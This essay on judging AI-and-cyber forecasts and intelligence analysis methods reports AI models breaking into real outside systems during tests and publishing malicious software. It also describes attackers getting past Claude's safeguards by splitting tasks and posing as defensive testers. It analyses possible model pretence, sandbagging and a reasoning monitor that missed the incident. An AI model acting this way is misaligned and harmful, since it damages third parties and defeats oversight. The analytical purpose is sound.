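Public evidence from 2024 points to fairly basic uses of AI rather than "more advanced uses". In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using chatbots for research, translation and simple coding. A state with more advanced uses would have tried to hide them, so the lack of a public case is weaker evidence against them than it would be against, say, the release of an open model.

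The ransomware judgement is also hard to settle precisely. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude, its AI model, to break into at least 17 organisations and demand payments, sometimes of more than $500,000. Ransomware normally encrypts the victim's data, but this criminal threatened to publish stolen data instead, so under a strict definition the case might be another kind of extortion. Still, at least one ransomware gang very probably used AI to write a phishing email in those two years.

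Official incident counts can neither confirm nor refute the NCSC's judgement that AI would almost certainly increase the "volume" and "impact" of cyber attacks. The NCSC classed 204 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2025. Constantin gives the figure for the following year as 80, out of 337 that needed the agency's support. But the judgement compares attacks with those that would have happened without AI, and nobody can count those.

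### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, provides the best test of the judgements about automation. In mid-September, the company detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It spent ten days investigating, banned the accounts involved, and notified the organisations affected.

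According to Anthropic, human operators chose about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built a system in which Claude directed widely available hacking tools. To get past Claude's safeguards, they broke the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and told Claude it was running defensive tests for a cybersecurity firm.

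Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Where this worked, it collected passwords, used them to reach other machines on the same network, sorted the stolen data by likely intelligence value and wrote up the results for the operators. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it. The attackers got into a small number of the targets.

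Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. Anthropic used the language of intelligence analysis but gave a confidence level without a likelihood. It did not publish the evidence linking the group to China.

Other security specialists doubted the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised its lack of technical indicators, such as the internet addresses or file signatures that defenders use to look for the same intruder on their own networks. Without them, outsiders could not confirm the attack. Beaumont also thought that existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model look powerful and in selling AI for defence. Anthropic also first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected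 this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Darktrace, which sells AI security products, accepts in *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) that attackers used AI throughout the campaign, but says only that they "allegedly" did so with minimal human involvement.

If Anthropic's account is broadly right, the campaign was not fully automated. People selected the victims and approved the important steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The campaign is therefore consistent with the October 2023 judgement on hacking and, so far, with the May 2025 judgement that skilled people would have to stay "in the loop". It also fits the May 2025 description of skilled attackers using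 automation to work at scale, and came four months after the NCSC had called that highly likely by 2027.

A less prominent judgement looks worse. In January 2024 the NCSC published a table predicting how much uplift, or extra ability, AI would give three types of attacker over the next two years. For the most capable states, the NCSC predicted only "minimal uplift" in lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others on the same network. Twenty months later, according to Anthropic, Claude was doing this largely by itself for a state-sponsored group. The NCSC might reply that a capable state could have done the same without Claude, and that saving labour is a small gain. The point can't be settled because the NCSC didn't define its grades of uplift, which range from "minimal" to "significant".

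### The step change in 2026

Evidence since then has come mainly from tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords.

On a loose definition this was automated hacking, since no person had chosen those systems as victims, but it was not "advanced". It also falls outside the scope of the NCSC's assessments, which cover hostile actors' use of AI, because an AI system that breaks into a company by mistake has no hostile actor behind it. The NCSC's judgements about attackers could therefore all have been correct without giving any warning of these incidents.

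On 1 December 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a statement by Peter Haigh. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models had just solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI. The institute had not planted a flaw in the simulated network for the models to find. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risk and expose fewer systems to the internet.

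Whether this counts against the May 2025 judgement depends on what the NCSC meant by the "development" of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks, which it called unlikely. If it meant building a system that can carry out such an attack, two models that solve a difficult exercise without a planted flaw come close to meeting the description. If it meant criminals or spies carrying one out, success in a simulation does not count. The assessment's next sentence, about skilled attackers remaining in the loop, suggests the second reading. Even so, a forecaster who gave a 30 per cent chance in May 2025 ought to raise it after such a result, and "unlikely" now looks too low for the rest of the period.

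In early November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. They ran software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

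That last detail supports a judgement the NCSC has repeated since 2024, that AI would mostly improve existing methods. In May 2025 the agency judged it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions in this way up to 2027, "rather than creating novel threat vectors". It still held this view in its annual review, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). The judgement has so far been one of the agency's more accurate ones.

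### Scoring the judgements

A Brier score is calculated from a single probability, so a scorer has to choose one from each range. The middle of "unlikely" is 0.30, which scores (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if the event does not happen and (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if it does. Lower scores are better. The judgement on fully automated hacking by 2025 therefore gets a good score of 0.09, though a forecast of 5 per cent would have scored 0.0025.

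Five of the six expired judgements can be scored in this way, leaving aside the one on volume and impact:

| Event | Probability used | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated hacking | 0.30 | No | 0.0900 |
| Open models ahead | 0.15 | No | 0.0225 |
| Slower progress | 0.30 | No | 0.0900 |
| More advanced uses by attackers | 0.30 | No | 0.0900 |
| AI adds to the ransomware threat | 0.65 | Yes | 0.1225 |
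| Average | | | 0.083 |

Five forecasts are far too few to measure calibration, although the Brier score of 0.083 is much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent. In all five cases events went the way the analysts thought more probable. If their probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, the chance of that was 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65, or about 19 per cent. The analysts may have been too cautious, but the result could equally be due to luck or to picking judgements that were easy to resolve.

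The average is also very sensitive to definitions. If a scorer counted an AI system doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work as "fully" automated, and took "by 2025" to include the whole of that year, the first score would rise from 0.09 to 0.49 and the average from 0.083 to 0.163. The analysts would then appear to have done about half as well on the same forecasts and events.

### Why a fair score is difficult

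"Fully automate computer hacking" could mean that AI replaces human hackers altogether, or that it completes one break-in without help. The first was never going to happen by 2025, but there was a serious chance of the second. In May 2025 the NCSC used a narrower phrase, covering only the end-to-end automation of "advanced" attacks, but again called it unlikely. Advanced attacks are a small part of all hacking, so giving the same probability to automating them may mean that the government had become more worried about automation, though readers cannot be sure from the published wording.

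A forecasting tournament would remove most of this doubt with a question such as "Before 1 January 2028, will any government cyber agency report that an AI system entered an organisation's network through a previously unknown flaw and stole data, with no human input after the choice of target?" Although this question would miss attacks that nobody detects or reports, and would cover less of the wider danger that worries ministers, people who disagreed about the answer in 2028 would at least be discussing the same event.

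The dates are vague as well. The October 2023 analysts wrote of risks "by 2025" and also of "the next 18 months", which ended in April 2025. For the forecast of AI-powered ransomware by 2028, EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) puts the deadline at the start of that year, whereas The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) puts it two years away. The forecast period is 14 months on the first reading and about 24 on the second. At a steady rate of attack, an 85 per cent chance over 24 months is about a 67 per cent chance over 14, which would be "likely" on the yardstick instead of "highly likely".

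The forecast also depends on what counts as "AI-powered malware". Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes about a dozen AI agents that wrote malicious software and tested it against security products, producing nearly 80 modules and more than 70 ways to avoid detection. Their operator later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data. If malware written by AI counts, the only part of the forecast yet to happen is an attack on a British victim in critical infrastructure. That sector is already a frequent target, with the NCSC handling more than 200 incidents affecting it and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, according to EconoTimes. If the malware has to consult an AI model while running, the forecast is much bolder.

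Other judgements are conditional. In May 2025 the NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, "assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations". Defences have since changed. According to Martin, the government has used advanced AI to find hundreds of potential security problems in its own networks, and has set aside £70 million for a centre to look for weaknesses in national infrastructure. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Whether critical systems become more vulnerable or safer, the NCSC could say that its condition was not met and that the forecast no longer applies.

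Conditions like this are understandable. The NCSC publishes its assessments partly so that people will improve their defences, and if they do, a forecast may then turn out wrong. Two forecasts would handle this better, one for critical systems whose owners have kept up with security fixes and one for those whose owners have not. Each could then be scored on the systems it covers.

Many of the remaining judgements are so safe that checking them reveals little. Five of the six key judgements in the May 2025 assessment contain the phrase "almost certainly", and the sixth contains "highly likely". One is that poor cyber security will almost certainly give capable attackers more opportunity to misuse AI, and it is hard to imagine that turning out false. The judgement on fully automated attacks could more easily prove wrong, but it is not among the key judgements.

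Safe claims also improve the average score without showing any extra skill. An "almost certain" judgement, treated as 97.5 per cent, scores just 0.0006 if it comes true, so adding ten of these to the five judgements scored above would improve the average from 0.083 to 0.028. A fair comparison needs a second forecaster answering the same questions, since both would then benefit from the easy ones.

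Some judgements cannot be resolved from public events. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November 2026 that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. If no attack comes, China may have been deterred or may be waiting for a crisis. The related forecast that China, Russia and other states will "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by 2028 is easier to check, but someone would still have to decide how often counts as routine.

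Probability terms can also change between the analyst and the public. In June 2026 the NCSC judged that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. EconoTimes reports that a government answer in Parliament on 8 July called such attacks on critical infrastructure "highly likely". The NCSC may have raised its estimate within weeks, or somebody may have used the terms loosely. In November the wording was weaker than the NCSC's. ABC News carried an Associated Press story saying that Britain would "likely" face AI attacks on its infrastructure, but the NCSC had used "highly likely", a different band, for its ransomware forecast. Anyone scoring these forecasts has to check the original wording each time, which most members of the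 public will not do.

### The Canadian comparison

The largest comparable check on intelligence forecasts is David Mandel and Alan Barnes's *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), which scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit that wrote about developments abroad. The unit's analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts, so scoring them did not require guessing what a word like "likely" meant.

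The forecasts did very well on both discrimination and calibration. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. The main fault was underconfidence. Events the analysts thought probable happened more often than they had forecast, and events they thought improbable happened less often. Underconfidence was greater for difficult forecasts and for those that mattered more to policy. Few forecasts fell between 40 and 60 per cent, so the analysts were not simply avoiding commitment by choosing probabilities near the middle of the scale. Mandel and Barnes removed much of the underconfidence by mathematically adjusting the probabilities to make them more extreme.

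The five expired British judgements fit this pattern, since an analyst who had been more confident in each would have scored better. Important warnings about AI are also the kind of forecast the Canadians were most cautious about. But perfectly calibrated analysts would have had a 19 per cent chance of the same run of results, so the five judgements are only weak evidence.

The Canadian result also might not carry over to AI, because foreign governments and armies have long histories that analysts can use as a guide, whereas AI models improve so fast that a two-year-old judgement may describe a different technology. The NCSC said in May 2025 that technical surprise was likely, and the solved hacking exercise came 19 months later. Mandel and Barnes also had no rival forecasts of the same events, so their study cannot show whether the analysts forecast better than well-informed outsiders, or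 how many of the questions were easy.

The NCSC is much better placed than outsiders to repeat the exercise on AI. It has classified evidence about attacks that never became public, and its analysts could record the probability they had in mind when they chose each expression of likelihood. It could then score those probabilities without publishing the evidence or the victims' names.

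## Analysis of competing hypotheses and related techniques

A Brier score measures how accurate an analyst's judgements were, but not how the analyst reached them. Structured analytic techniques, the written procedures that agencies teach their analysts, are meant to improve the reasoning behind those judgements. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with every explanation, then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. ACH seems well suited to AI incidents, because the same model behaviour can have an innocent or an alarming explanation.

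### Three families of technique

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), the US government's guide to the techniques, sorts them into three families. As Artner and colleagues summarise them, diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments easier to see, contrarian techniques challenge current thinking, and imaginative techniques encourage new perspectives. The key assumptions check and ACH are diagnostic, devil's advocacy is contrarian, and red team analysis is imaginative.

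In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what a judgement takes for granted, then ask what supports each assumption and what would follow if it were wrong. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper that did this for a widely shared judgement. The paper identified four assumptions, set out the evidence for and against each, noted the gaps, and looked for signs that an assumption had once been correct but no longer was. The NCSC took the first of these steps in 2024 by stating its assumption about transformative AI.

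Checking assumptions takes little effort and can prevent serious mistakes. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that it had meant to run offline. The lack of an internet connection was an assumption that someone could have checked by trying to connect.

A devil's advocate argues as strongly as possible for a minority view, whether or not the advocate believes it. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer, the CIA analyst who devised ACH, gives the example of the head of an American facility abroad who is worried about terrorism. Staff asked to review the existing security measures may feel pressure to find them satisfactory, whereas someone told to plan an attack on the building has the job of finding weaknesses. AI companies usually use "red-teaming" to mean something like this, with staff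 trying to make a model misbehave.

The evidence on devil's advocacy is mixed. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which the technique did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the view under attack. This may be because a group feels it has dealt with an objection once it has heard someone play the part of the objector.

In what intelligence agencies call red team analysis, a group plays an adversary and works out what that adversary would do. The aim is to avoid mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that an adversary thinks like the analyst. Heuer recalls that in 1977 many American analysts dismissed evidence of an apparent South African nuclear test site because they could see no enemy against whom the country could usefully use the bomb. He thought several analysts had to act out different roles in an organised game,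 because imagining the other side's view was not enough. They could run such a game in a day with almost no preparation.

### ACH in eight steps

The Claude incidents are a good worked example because Anthropic changed its explanation of them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September it added a fourth incident and published a longer assessment of the causes. The same outside partner had built all the tests. In each test, the model was given a fictional target and a piece of secret information to retrieve, and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

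The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's live database. The matrix below compares possible explanations for the model's behavior. The author chose the explanations and scores for illustration, while the evidence comes from Anthropic.

Step 1 is to list the possible explanations, ideally so that exactly one of them must be true:

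- **Honest mistake:** the model weighed the evidence fairly and concluded that it was in a simulation.
- **Biased reasoning:** the model could recognise signs of a real system, but interpreted them in ways that let it carry on with the task.
- **Pretence:** the model knew the systems were real and wrote that they were simulated.
- **Separate goal:** the model was pursuing an aim beyond the exercise.

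In step 2, the analyst lists the significant evidence, including the absence of things they would expect to see if an explanation were true. In step 3, the analyst puts the explanations in columns and the evidence in rows, and scores each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst considers each piece of evidence against every explanation before going on to the next piece.

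| Evidence | Honest mistake | Biased reasoning | Pretence | Separate goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A configuration mistake left the internet connection open | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated | +2 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Other copies of the model, seeing its evidence piece by piece, took most of it as a sign of real systems | −2 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Extra signs of a real system changed what the model wrote, but not significantly what it did | −2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
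| A flat statement that the system was real always stopped the original plan | +2 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no departure from the exercise | +1 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Readings of the model's internal activity hinted at unstated doubts | −1 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| **Sum of negative scores** | **−5** | **0** | **−3** | **−3** |

Three of the rows come from experiments. Anthropic took each result Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed it to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said so in only 1 per cent of its actions.

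Anthropic also edited what the model had seen and reran it from fixed points in the record. In reruns that started when the model was about to commit to its plan, adding more signs that the system was real increased how often it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11 per cent of reruns to 88 per cent. It went ahead with the plan in about 45 per cent of reruns whether or not those signs were added. When a line stated that the system was on the public internet, the model never went ahead, although in 22 per cent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

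The evidence from internal activity is weaker. Anthropic has tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In 19 per cent of the actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, one of these tools picked up a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic doesn't treat this as decisive, because the tool's output can include things that weren't in the model's internal activity.

In step 4 the analyst reconsiders the explanations and deletes evidence that does not help to distinguish them. This includes the configuration mistake, which fits all four explanations equally well. A reader who saw only the trimmed matrix would miss that this mistake is also the easiest cause to fix, and that Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

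The model's own statements hardly distinguish the explanations either, since a model that was mistaken, biased or pretending might write much the same thing. In July, Anthropic relied on such statements when it said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". A matrix might have exposed the weakness of this evidence in July by making someone ask whether the statements would look any different under another explanation.

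Step 5 ranks the explanations by their total negative scores, ignoring the positive ones, and biased reasoning comes first. Anthropic similarly blamed biased reasoning together with recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. This agreement only weakly supports the matrix, because the author knew Anthropic's conclusion before choosing the scores. Biased reasoning also avoids negative scores partly because it is so vague that it would still have fitted if the model had ignored the flat statement that the system was real.

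Step 6 tests whether the ranking depends on a few items. Without the two rows that count most against the honest-mistake explanation, its score rises from −5 to −1 and it moves into second place. The experiment with separate copies is open to challenge because the copies lacked the context of the exercise, whereas the model had been told it was offline. The model's instructions gave it some reason to expect a simulation, so part of the gap between 79 per cent and 1 per cent may have been reasonable. The rerun experiment is harder to dismiss because it shows that the model's actions depended little on what it said about its surroundings.

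In step 7 the analyst reports how likely each explanation is, not just the favourite. In step 8 the analyst names future observations that would change the ranking. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with wide access to the records. If it found that Mythos 5 had tried to hide something, the pretence explanation would become more likely.

One matrix could not cover all four incidents, because a single explanation would hide differences that matter for preventing a repeat. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but took it to be part of the exercise. In reruns, proof that the company was real made almost no difference to how often the model engaged with it, while a notice forbidding access cut the rate from about 69 to 23 per cent. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work.

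Anthropic could also rerun a model with one fact changed, which intelligence analysts cannot do with a foreign government's decision. ACH is a way of weighing evidence that the analyst can't easily add to. When investigators can rerun a model, they can design an experiment for which the rival explanations predict different results. Asking what each explanation predicts is still useful, but the ACH scores matter less.

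### Where ACH departs from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard mathematical method for revising a probability given new evidence. For each hypothesis, it requires the probability of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and also the hypothesis's probability before the evidence arrived, called the prior, which ACH does not include.

Suppose a model does badly on a test of a dangerous ability. From past experience, the testers put the probability of honest failure at 0.9 and of deliberate underperformance at 0.1. They then find that the model does much better when they reword the questions. They think this result has a probability of 0.2 if the failure was honest and 0.8 if it was deliberate. In an ACH matrix, the result would count against honest failure and not against deliberate underperformance, so ACH would favour deliberate underperformance. By Bayes' rule, the probability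 of honest failure is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

The testers should be more suspicious than before, since the probability of deliberate underperformance has risen from 10 to 31 per cent. But honest failure is still more than twice as likely. A second, independent result of the same strength would reduce the probability of honest failure to 36 per cent, making deliberate underperformance the more likely explanation.

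Leaving out the prior amounts to treating every hypothesis as equally probable at the start. This may be fair for a new kind of incident, for which nobody has a reliable prior, but it treats far-fetched explanations as being as likely as ordinary ones before the evidence is considered. In the Mythos 5 matrix, the separate-goal hypothesis scores as well as the pretence hypothesis, although an analyst might have thought it much less likely at the outset.

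ACH also discards evidence in favour of a hypothesis. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support an accident and one counts strongly against it, giving it a score of −2. One of the five items counts mildly against sabotage and the rest are neutral, so sabotage scores −1 and ranks higher. Now suppose each of the four supporting items is twice as probable given an accident as given sabotage, and the remaining item is four times as probable given sabotage. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand and the items are independent, the odds are (2 × 2 × 2 × 2) / 4, or 4 to 1, in favour of an accident.

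Heuer's reason for the rule was that people tend to collect support for an explanation they already like, and the same support may fit its rivals just as well. Critics trace the rule to Karl Popper's argument that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Popper was writing about universal claims, such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes, but explanations of particular events are seldom so easy to refute. Bayes' rule deals with Heuer's worry without discarding any evidence, because evidence that is equally probable under every hypothesis leaves their probabilities unchanged.

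The scores are also ambiguous, so two analysts who agree about the evidence can rank the explanations in opposite orders. Suppose both think that five pieces of evidence count mildly against an accident and three count more heavily against sabotage. Both score the first five at −1 each, which gives the accident −5. One analyst scores the other three at −2 each, which gives sabotage −6 and ranks it below the accident. The other reserves −2 for near-contradictions and scores them at −1 each, which gives sabotage −3 and ranks it above the accident.

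ACH users can also count the same evidence twice. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, cite an experiment in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent. The Mythos 5 matrix may have a similar fault, because Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify what its models had written, and one flaw in that method could affect several rows.

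Bayes' rule is hard to apply in practice because someone has to supply the probabilities. Nobody knows exactly how likely a biased model would be to stop when told that a system was real. But an analyst who enters +1 in that cell has made a rough guess at the same probability without stating it.

### Experiments on ACH

Few researchers have tested ACH, and most of their results are discouraging. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British analysts to use ACH or not. The analysts had about 14 months' experience on average. The ACH group had just completed their employer's training in the technique, and the others took it after the experiment.

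The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language. Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities from these figures, assuming that the characteristics were independent within each tribe.

The ACH group's probabilities were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points and the control group's by 21. Random numbers would have been wrong by 33. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but there is no sign that ACH helped. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but their sum averaged 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 per cent in the control group. ACH did not significantly improve the ranking of the tribes either, although ranking is what the technique is for.

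Neither group did well. An analyst who ignored all 12 clues and used the tribes' shares of the population as estimates would have been wrong by only about 10 points. According to Karvetski and Mandel, the ACH group was less likely than the control group to use those shares, a kind of prior that the matrix leaves out.

ACH's one clear benefit was that analysts who used it were much better at judging which clues were useful. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the clues' true value, compared with 0.17 in the control group. But among analysts who used ACH, those who rated the clues well did not give more accurate final probabilities, whereas in the control group they did. ACH seems to have helped analysts identify the useful clues but not combine them.

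About 80 per cent of the control group drew up a similar matrix without being asked, and Dhami and colleagues found that the ACH group did not follow all the steps, so the experiment did not cleanly compare ACH with unaided thinking. It is better evidence of what happens when an agency trains junior analysts in ACH than of what someone who followed the method strictly could achieve. Dhami and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to look for or favour evidence that supports a preferred view.

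Critics could also object that real intelligence does not come with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel tried to meet this objection by using vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to decide whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence came from background checks, which used words such as "likely", and from informants with reliability ratings.

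The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers measured whether people's judgements were consistent with one another and with their own readings of the evidence. ACH gave no advantage on any measure. The six cases were three pairs with the details swapped, so a consistent person would have given matching answers within each pair. Answers within pairs differed by an average of 22 points in the ACH group and 18 in the control group, a difference of borderline statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to evidence that should have had none, about a third as much as they gave to conclusive evidence. However, the participants were not analysts and had only a one-slide overview of ACH and instructions during the task.

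Other tests have mostly had similar results. According to Karvetski and Mandel's summary of a 2019 study by Whitesmith, ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. In an experiment with 191 law students, ACH did not change how they rated a suspect's guilt, and only about a third of those trained in it said they had used the matrix.

The early results were more favourable. Artner and colleagues describe two experiments from 2000, in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. A 2004 Mitre Corporation experiment, with just 24 participants divided among four conditions, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among people without an intelligence background. Mandel is an author of several of the unfavourable studies, so the results from Whitesmith and the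 law students are important corroboration from other researchers.

Some of the same researchers later tested whether the layout of the matrix matters. They asked 161 people at a British university, mostly students, to choose between two hypotheses using 12 pieces of evidence. Some saw the usual ACH matrix, some saw a version with the hypotheses in rows instead of columns, and some read the evidence as text. Only the group with the hypotheses in rows was less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone. If other studies confirm this, swapping the rows and columns would be an easy improvement.

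The researchers also tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets before training. Two-thirds weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, and only 19 per cent relied on supporting evidence alone. Nine people looked only at evidence against each hypothesis, as ACH prescribes. Just three of them changed their minds when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with 98 per cent of those who weighed both kinds.

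This suggests that ACH may correct for a bias that many analysts do not have. But the test did not cover bias in interpreting evidence, which is an important form of it, because participants were given a matrix that already showed whether each item supported or contradicted each hypothesis. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model was biased in how it interpreted the evidence.

### Correcting and averaging judgements afterwards

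The experiment with 50 British analysts also tested two corrections that require no training. The first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose an analyst gives the four explanations of the Mythos 5 incident 30, 60, 40 and 20 per cent, which add up to 150. Dividing each by 1.5 gives 20, 40, 27 and 13. A slightly more complicated version of this adjustment reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Simple division would have reduced it to 13.

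The second correction averaged the adjusted answers of different analysts. Combining all 50 reduced the error to 9 points, 61 per cent less than at the start. Averaging the answers of three analysts gave most of the benefit, and a small team investigating an AI incident could manage that. Forecasting tournaments use the same principle on a larger scale.

These gains are less impressive than they look. Repeating the tribes' population shares would have been about as accurate as combining the answers of all 50 analysts. Averaging also reduced the error in random numbers, because it pulls extreme answers towards the middle. But the analysts did have some real knowledge to pool, because averaging their answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random numbers did not do. Adjusting the figures to total 100 per cent works only if the list of explanations is complete and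 the explanations do not overlap. If the true cause of an AI incident is missing from the list, the adjusted figures will be too high overall.

### Transparency and review

Supporters of structured techniques respond to these experiments by arguing that accuracy is not the techniques' only purpose. Artner and colleagues report the argument that the techniques make an analyst's reasoning visible, so readers can challenge the conclusion with different assumptions or information. The techniques can also help a group find exactly where its members disagree. A technique that didn't make the first draft more accurate could still be useful if it helped reviewers catch more of the mistakes.

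RAND's pilot review gives some support to this view. Artner and colleagues read 63 reports from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council, and found that 18 used or mentioned structured techniques. Those 18 generally covered a wider range of outcomes and separated assumptions from judgements somewhat better than the others, which tended to assume that current trends would continue.

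However, the review was small, relied on the reviewers' opinions of quality, and did not check whether the judgements came true. The techniques were not assigned at random, so more careful analysts may have been more likely to use them. The reviewers did not identify ACH in any of the 18 reports, most of which used scenarios. Some analysts may have used it without mentioning it, but then it would not have made their reasoning more transparent to readers.

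Even reports that openly used a technique did not always make their reasoning clear. Most of the scenario papers in one group did not explain how the scenarios were developed. Many analysts told Artner and colleagues that the techniques took too long, especially for urgent reports, although advocates replied that using them early could save time in editing.

A deeper problem arises if the written record does not show what drove the conclusion. In the British experiment, the ACH group's ratings of the clues were almost unrelated to the accuracy of their final answers. A supervisor who checked those ratings would have found them sensible and might have trusted the conclusion too much. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its monitoring of AI models. A monitor that read Mythos 5's written reasoning would have missed the incident, because it concluded from the reasoning that the surroundings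 were simulated.

None of these experiments measured whether reviewers catch more errors when they have a matrix, so the case for transparency is plausible but unproven. The Mythos 5 matrix shows one possible benefit, since a reviewer who doubts the experiment with separate copies can remove that row and see whether the ranking changes. Without the descriptions of the evidence that accompany the scores, the reviewer would see only a number such as −2 and would not know what to doubt.

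Organisations working on AI have adopted some of these techniques, including Foretell's scenarios and the NCSC's stated assumption. Neither is a worked comparison of explanations for an AI risk that outsiders could check. An investigator could produce one without ACH's scoring rule by giving, for each explanation, its probability, the evidence that fits it least well and the result that would change the estimate. Several investigators could do this separately and then average their probabilities.

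## Scenarios, warning indicators and exercises

Analysis of competing hypotheses compares explanations for something that has already happened. Many questions about AI concern events that have never happened, so analysts have no past frequencies to extrapolate from. Planners handle such questions by describing several possible futures, choosing signs that would show which one is developing, and rehearsing the decisions they might face.

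### Building a set of scenarios

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) traces scenario analysis to Herman Kahn and others at RAND in the 1960s. The method's most famous success was at the oil company Shell, which used scenarios to get through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. People remember the Shell case because the method worked there, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works.

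A scenario team begins by listing drivers, the forces that could lead to different futures. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus that prioritizes drivers that are both important and uncertain. A trend that everyone expects, such as cheaper AI, belongs in every scenario and so cannot distinguish between them. The team then combines the drivers' possible outcomes, so two drivers with two outcomes each give four scenarios, and three give eight.

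As an illustration, suppose the two drivers are how many groups have the strongest AI systems, and whether outsiders can test those systems reliably. Each scenario needs at least one indicator, an observable event that would suggest it was coming true:

| | Outsiders can test models reliably | Outsiders cannot test models reliably |
|---|---|---|
| **A few companies have the strongest systems** | Governments approve each release. Indicator: a regulator delays a model because of its own test results | Governments depend on what companies tell them. Indicator: a serious incident comes to light through a victim or a leak |
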